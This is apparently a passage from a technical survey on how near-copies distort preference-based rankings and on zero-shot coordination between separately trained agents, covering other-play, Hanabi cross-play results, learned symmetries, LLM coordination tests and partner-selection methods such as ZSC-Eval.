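Like Elo, the fit ranks answers by their average win rate when every pair meets equally often, so romance initially ranks first. Adding a near-copy of the food answer moves art into first place, because art beats food every time and that win now counts twice. The Borda count, described in the section on voting methods, has the same weakness. More votes would only make these percentages more precise, so art would stay first.

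Noise and disagreement among voters also differ in who benefits from copying. With noise, a producer gains by copying its own strong model, but when voters disagree, copying an answer can help a rival that does especially well against that answer.

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy gives less weight to answers that have close neighbours. They represent each answer as a point in a space of possible answers and weight it by the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A near-copy's weight therefore comes mostly from its original. If the two food answers share the weight of one, romance returns to first place with 70 to art's 65. Procaccia and colleagues prove that a copy's effect on the weighted scores becomes arbitrarily small as the copy gets closer to the original, provided that people value similar answers similarly and that the data reflect the true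 win rates.

The combined weight stays nearly the same, but it can be split very unevenly between two near-copies. In one of their examples, an answer with a weight of 0.375 gains a close neighbour, and the two end up with weights of 0.025 and 0.395. Berriaud and Wattenhofer's method, described in the previous section, keeps the weights of such neighbours similar.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried their method on generated descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of voters, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art with the standard fit, but all three topics' scores stayed about the same with the weighted fit. They designed this example to show the problem and caution that it does not measure how often near-copies distort real training data.

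Neither remedy solves the problem that the other addresses. Giving each Aya copy half weight would reduce the copies' influence on other models' ratings, but each would still have its own noisy score, and the company could still advertise the higher one. Self-ranking would cap one food answer at the score of the other, but both would still count in the average for art. Weighting also requires a measure of similarity, which is easier to find for answers than for commercial models because anyone can compare the answers' text.

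Which problem matters more on Arena depends on how far its votes depart from the Bradley-Terry model. Tang and colleagues found a small misfit in older Chatbot Arena data, which suggests that noise is the larger concern there, at least for leaderboards with few votes per pair. But even a small misfit could matter when neighbouring models are only a few points apart.

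## Cooperative play between agents with equivalent conventions

In most of the cases so far, copies distorted an evaluation, and the remedies were meant to count them as one. In cooperative games, equivalent strategies may have to stay separate, because partners who choose different ones both fail. This happened in Tewolde and colleagues' colour game, where a player who picked yellow earned nothing with a partner who picked blue. It also happens when developers train agents separately and then pair them for the first time, a problem called zero-shot coordination.

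### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they receive nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. The levers have no labels, so the players cannot settle on, say, the leftmost.

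An agent trained in self-play, where its partner is a copy of itself, learns to pull one of the nine levers worth 1.0. It scores 1.0 with its own copies. But if training is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, two agents from separate training runs choose the same lever only one time in nine, so they average 0.11. Two agents that both choose the 0.9 lever always score 0.9, and they can coordinate on it without prior agreement because no other lever is worth that amount.

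Evaluators can detect the problem with a cross-play matrix, a payoff matrix whose entries are the results of pairing separately trained agents. The diagonal shows each agent with its own copy. For agents that pull two of the 1.0 levers, A and B, or the 0.9 lever, the matrix is:

| | Pulls A | Pulls B | Pulls the 0.9 lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pulls B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pulls the 0.9 lever | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

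Like rock and paper, A and B are equivalent under relabelling but not clones. Without the agent that pulls B, the test would no longer show that agents that pull A fail with some equally good partners.

Real clones still distort averages in a matching game. Suppose that six of ten agents pull A, three pull B and one pulls the 0.9 lever. Each agent that pulls A matches five of its nine possible partners and averages 0.56. Those that pull B average 0.22, and the last agent averages 0. The most common convention looks best because copies raise one another's averages, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, where copying scissors helped rock.

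### Training with a relabelled partner

In the lever game, any relabelling of the nine 1.0 levers among themselves is a symmetry, but the 0.9 lever must keep its label. In a game with many steps, a symmetry must also preserve what each player sees and the probabilities of what happens next.

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, trains an agent to do well with a partner whose labels have been shuffled. Let $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ be the expected return when the two players follow policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$, and let $\Phi$ be the set of symmetries. Other-play maximises

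$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

where $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the second player's policy after a random relabelling. A policy of pulling lever A scores 1/9, because the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine. Pulling the 0.9 lever scores 0.9, so other-play selects it. Ordinary self-play would never choose this lever. In practice, each agent sees the game through its own random relabelling in every training episode, and the rest of the training algorithm stays the same.

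### Self-play and cross-play in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. The team tries to build five stacks, one per colour, by playing cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. Three mistakes end the game. Players may give hints about the colour or rank of a partner's cards, and skilled teams use these hints to convey more than their literal meaning. Renaming the colours leaves the game unchanged, which gives 5! = 120 symmetries.

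The experiment compared four training methods based on the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then a leading method for self-play in Hanabi: SAD alone, SAD with an auxiliary task (predicting whether each card is playable), SAD with other-play, and SAD with both. For each method, Hu and colleagues trained 12 networks (three runs of each of four designs) and paired them with one another.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst network |
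|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD, other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD, auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD, auxiliary task, other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores are nearly identical and don't measure how well the agents play with partners they weren't trained with. One SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another agent interpreted the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

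Other-play does not remove every private convention. Judging by the last column, the worst network trained with SAD and other-play averaged only about 0.5 points with the other 11. One network in this group used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so shuffling the colours during training does not discourage it.

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. In the 20 comparisons on the same deck, the score with the other-play agent was higher in 15, tied in two and lower in three. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a high cross-play score within one training method does not guarantee success with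 people.

### Two ways to follow up a success

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show that other-play can have several solutions that fail when paired with one another. In their example, two players each choose between two equivalent levers in two rounds. A match scores 1 and a mismatch scores -1, and each player sees the other's first choice before the second round.

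In the first round, the players can only guess. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. If they don't match, they guess again. Either plan has an expected return of 0.5, because the second round earns 1 after a match and 0 on average after a mismatch. Both plans maximise the other-play objective. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail after a match, and the expected return is −0.5. If training produces each plan half the time, the average cross-play return is 0, the same as for random play.

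Relabelling cannot turn one plan into the other, because a player who repeats a lever still does so when the levers' names are swapped for the whole episode. Other-play therefore never prepares an agent for a partner who follows the other plan. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such incompatible solutions may explain why agents trained with plain other-play score more than eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi.

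A label-free coordination game defines the problem precisely. Each designer receives the same game with its labels shuffled at random, trains a whole team on that version, and contributes one player. The mixed team then plays the original game. The best learning algorithm is the one with the highest expected return when every designer uses it.

Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play becomes optimal in this sense if the designers also share a rule for breaking ties. In their implementation, each designer trains up to 32 policies, converts records of play into a form without labels, and scores them with a neural network whose weights are random but fixed. The designer keeps the highest-scoring policy. In two small games, the chosen policies came close to the best possible cross-play results.

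The designers have to agree on the random weights beforehand, but zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without such arbitrary agreements. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the label-free problem is the wrong target, even though they can solve it. They propose that designers share only general ideas for a learning algorithm, and no code, parameters or random seeds. "Repeat what worked" might count as such an idea. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

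### Finding equivalences automatically

Other-play requires a list of the game's symmetries. These are obvious in Hanabi, but finding all the symmetries of an arbitrary game is as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure, and no known algorithm does that quickly in every case.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel et al., 2025) uses a broader kind of equivalence that agents can learn. An expected return symmetry is a renaming of actions and observations that turns every optimal self-play policy into another optimal one. The definition uses policies that sometimes explore, so it also covers situations that optimal play would never reach. The renaming does not have to preserve the rules of the game. Suppose two players earn 1 immediately if both choose the first option, and 1 a step later if both choose the second. Swapping the options changes when the reward arrives,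 so it is not a relabelling symmetry, but it is an expected return symmetry.

To find such renamings, an agent first trains a pool of self-play policies. It then fixes a swap of two actions and searches for the change of observations that goes with it, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[J(\phi(\pi))\big]$$

over renamings $\phi$, where $\pi$ is drawn from the pool. The agent keeps the renamings that best preserve the return and uses them for other-play. Each agent in the experiment did this independently, with its own pool.

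Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, use a method that needs no list of the game's symmetries, given or learned. Many training algorithms give agents a small bonus for keeping their choices random, which encourages exploration. They prove that if the bonus is large enough, an idealised version of training always reaches the same policy, and that this policy respects every symmetry of the game. The proof does not cover training with noisy steps of finite size, and they withdrew an earlier claim that it did. After training, each agent always takes its most probable action, which recovers much of the performance lost to randomness.

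Both teams tested two-player Hanabi with the same basic algorithm, independent PPO, though with different settings:

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Muglich and colleagues: no symmetries | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Muglich and colleagues: other-play, 120 colour relabellings | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Muglich and colleagues: other-play, 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |
| Forkel and colleagues: small randomness bonus (0.01) | 24.51 | 15.45 |
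| Forkel and colleagues: larger randomness bonus (0.05) | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The 11 learned symmetries helped far more than all 120 colour relabellings, presumably because they also covered conventions unrelated to colour. But changing one ordinary training setting did even better, slightly beating the previous best cross-play score of 24.30. The two baselines also differ a lot (4.02 and 15.45), so part of self-play's apparent failure depends on how researchers set it up.

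Neither method works in every game. In OvercookedV2, a kitchen game, the learned symmetries raised the cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores nearly closed, mostly because the agents became worse at the game. Muglich and colleagues also note that their method cannot reconcile the two plans in the game with two levers.

A large randomness bonus fails in the original lever game. When the bonus is large enough to guarantee a single outcome, the partner plays almost at random and pulls each lever about one time in ten. Each 1.0 lever then earns about 0.10 on average and the 0.9 lever only 0.09, so the agent prefers the 1.0 levers but cannot choose among them. It would prefer the 0.9 lever only if the partner reliably pulled that lever too.

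Forkel and colleagues give a similar example. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. She can switch a light on or off without penalty, give up points to show him the animal, or quit for a payoff of 1. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The light is useless without a prior agreement, so Alice should show a stranger the animal. When the penalty for showing it is 3, training with a large bonus finds this solution, which earns 7. When the penalty is 8, showing the animal still earns 2, but the trained agents quit for 1 because Bob was too random during training for showing him the animal to be worthwhile.

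### Language models and labels

Language models read descriptions of a game, so they can also use the names in it to coordinate. In the light game, a pair might notice that "cat" comes before "dog" in the alphabet and "off" before "on". *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this helps, using a version in which showing the animal guarantees a payoff of 5, after a deduction of 5.

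Pairs of different models generally scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat and coordinated well with itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, it wrote that neither meaning was better but used this code anyway, while GPT-5.2 described the opposite code as the natural one. Alphabetical order is not a reliable way to choose a code, since in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*). More capable models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-14B, a small model, usually showed the animal, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

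Agents may also have to choose between a distinctive label and a higher payoff. Hayler and colleagues built a lever game in which one lever has a slightly higher payoff, 1.01, and another is marked with a big red arrow. Partners can coordinate on either lever if they both choose it. When the models wrote programs to play the game, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff.

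A short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to show the animal consistently and earn 5. It lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in six of nine test games and GPT-5.2's in five. But it made the models too cautious in games where they could have developed a convention as they played.

### Many seeds, few conventions

An agent's cross-play score depends on which partners the evaluator collects. Evaluators usually run one training program with several random seeds and pair the resulting agents. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this can substitute for pairing agents from programs written by separate teams. They varied details such as the network design and learning rate schedule to create 22 implementations of other-play for Yokai, a cooperative card game, and trained eight policies with each. They discarded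 11 implementations whose self-play was too weak. Average cross-play scores for the rest were 4.89 within implementations and 4.85 across them, so using different seeds was a reasonable substitute for this method and game.

One of the remaining implementations produced three weak policies out of eight. At least one of them appears in 18 of the 28 possible pairs, so they affect the average more than their number suggests. When estimating uncertainty, Wolski and colleagues use each seed in only one pair per implementation. This makes the pairs independent but doesn't change the chance that a randomly chosen pair includes a weak policy.

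Training with different random seeds is a poor way to get a variety of conventions when training favours one of them. In a small matching game from *ConventionPlay* (2026), self-play mostly found conventions that were easy to discover, and only a few policies used the hardest ones. In a game described in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), standard training typically reached the same one of two conventions. If a convention appears in 5% of runs, there is a 54% chance that 12 seeds will miss it.

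A high cross-play score can mean that the game needs no arbitrary convention, or only that training always produces the same one. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that five separately trained driving agents did about as well with one another as with their own copies. This is good evidence that the agents are compatible, but it doesn't show how they would do with drivers who learned differently. By contrast, in the tasks selected for *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), teams that had trained together scored higher than teams assembled from different seeds of the same algorithm.

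*ConventionPlay* balances its test by using one hand-written partner for each of the four conventions. This is possible only when the evaluator knows all the conventions, and it assumes that a future partner is equally likely to use any of them. If one convention already dominates, as when nearly everyone drives on the right, an evaluator may prefer to keep the actual proportions.

### Selecting partners by the responses they need

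In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) offer a procedure for games whose conventions nobody has listed. They first train many candidate partners, each with its own extra rewards or penalties for particular events, such as picking up a certain ingredient. The candidates still earn the ordinary game reward, which discourages sabotage. Alongside each candidate, they train a best response, an agent that learns to work well with it.

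They then choose the candidate partners whose best responses differ most. Comparing the partners' own behavior would be less useful, because partners that behave differently can still test the same skill. For example, one may stand still and another may wander around the kitchen, but both may leave all the cooking to the agent under test.

To compare best responses, Wang and colleagues count how often each event occurs in a game and collect the counts for best response $i$ in a list $\theta_i$. The similarity of two best responses is $K_{ij} = \theta_i\cdot\theta_j$, and the procedure looks for the set $S$ of partners with the largest determinant:

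$$\max_{S}\ \det(K_S).$$

For two lists of length 1, the determinant is the squared sine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the best responses have no events in common, 0.03 if the angle is 10 degrees and 0 if they are identical. A copy is therefore never chosen for the set, whereas copies still slightly increased the determinant-based diversity measure that Perez Nieves and colleagues used for competitive training. Trying every set is usually impossible. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses this criterion to pick 12 partners from up to 60 candidates, so there can be about 1.4 trillion possible sets. Wang and colleagues sample sets at random, favouring those with large determinants, and keep the best. They also add half-trained versions of the chosen partners to vary their skill.

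An agent's score with a partner is its return divided by the best response's return with that partner. If the agent's return is 60 and the best response's is 80, the score is 0.75. This keeps partners with whom high returns are easy from dominating the result. The overall score is the average of the middle half of these scores, which makes it less sensitive to outliers. Leaving out the lowest quarter can also hide the failures that matter most here, because an agent that fails completely with a fifth of its partners may lose little or nothing.

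Wang and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of five training methods with rankings from games against people in Overcooked, the kitchen game that preceded OvercookedV2. These are the rank correlations for two kitchen layouts:

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Imitations of human players | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

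Self-play partners were the worst at predicting how methods rank with people. On Counter Circuit, the method they ranked first came fourth with people. But the evidence is weak, because with only five methods, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90. Every set of partners also ranked plain self-play last, so the rankings differ only in the order of the other four methods.

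In a simulated football task with three cooperating players, self-play was clearly the weakest method, scoring 0.20 while the other six scored between 0.66 and 0.81. The top five were within 0.06 of one another, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the results don't show which was best.

Overcooked may be a poor test of conventions. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that agents failed with new partners largely because those partners led them into situations they had not met in training. Wang and colleagues noticed a related problem. Self-play did well on two popular layouts, so those layouts were of little use for telling the methods apart.

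Event counts can also miss the distinctions that matter in the lever game. If an evaluator counts how often an agent pulls "a lever that pays 1.0", the best responses to all nine conventions look identical, and the procedure treats the nine partners as copies. In a kitchen, a partner who passes on the left and one who passes on the right may produce the same number of soups but collide with each other. The evaluator can catch this by pairing each partner with every other partner's best response, the same kind of swap that would test suspected duplicates among the rock-paper-scissors programs.

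*JaxAHT* (2026), a library for testing teamwork with unfamiliar partners, runs a cross-play test, which pairs the best response to one partner with other partners. It also compares how the agents behave, because a best response may fail with a very similar partner just because it is fragile. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) builds the cross-play test into training. It rewards each of ten partners for scoring well in self-play and badly with the best responses to the others. This produces incompatible partners without a list of conventions, but a partner could also earn the reward by recognising strangers and refusing to cooperate, which is not a convention a good teammate could learn to follow.
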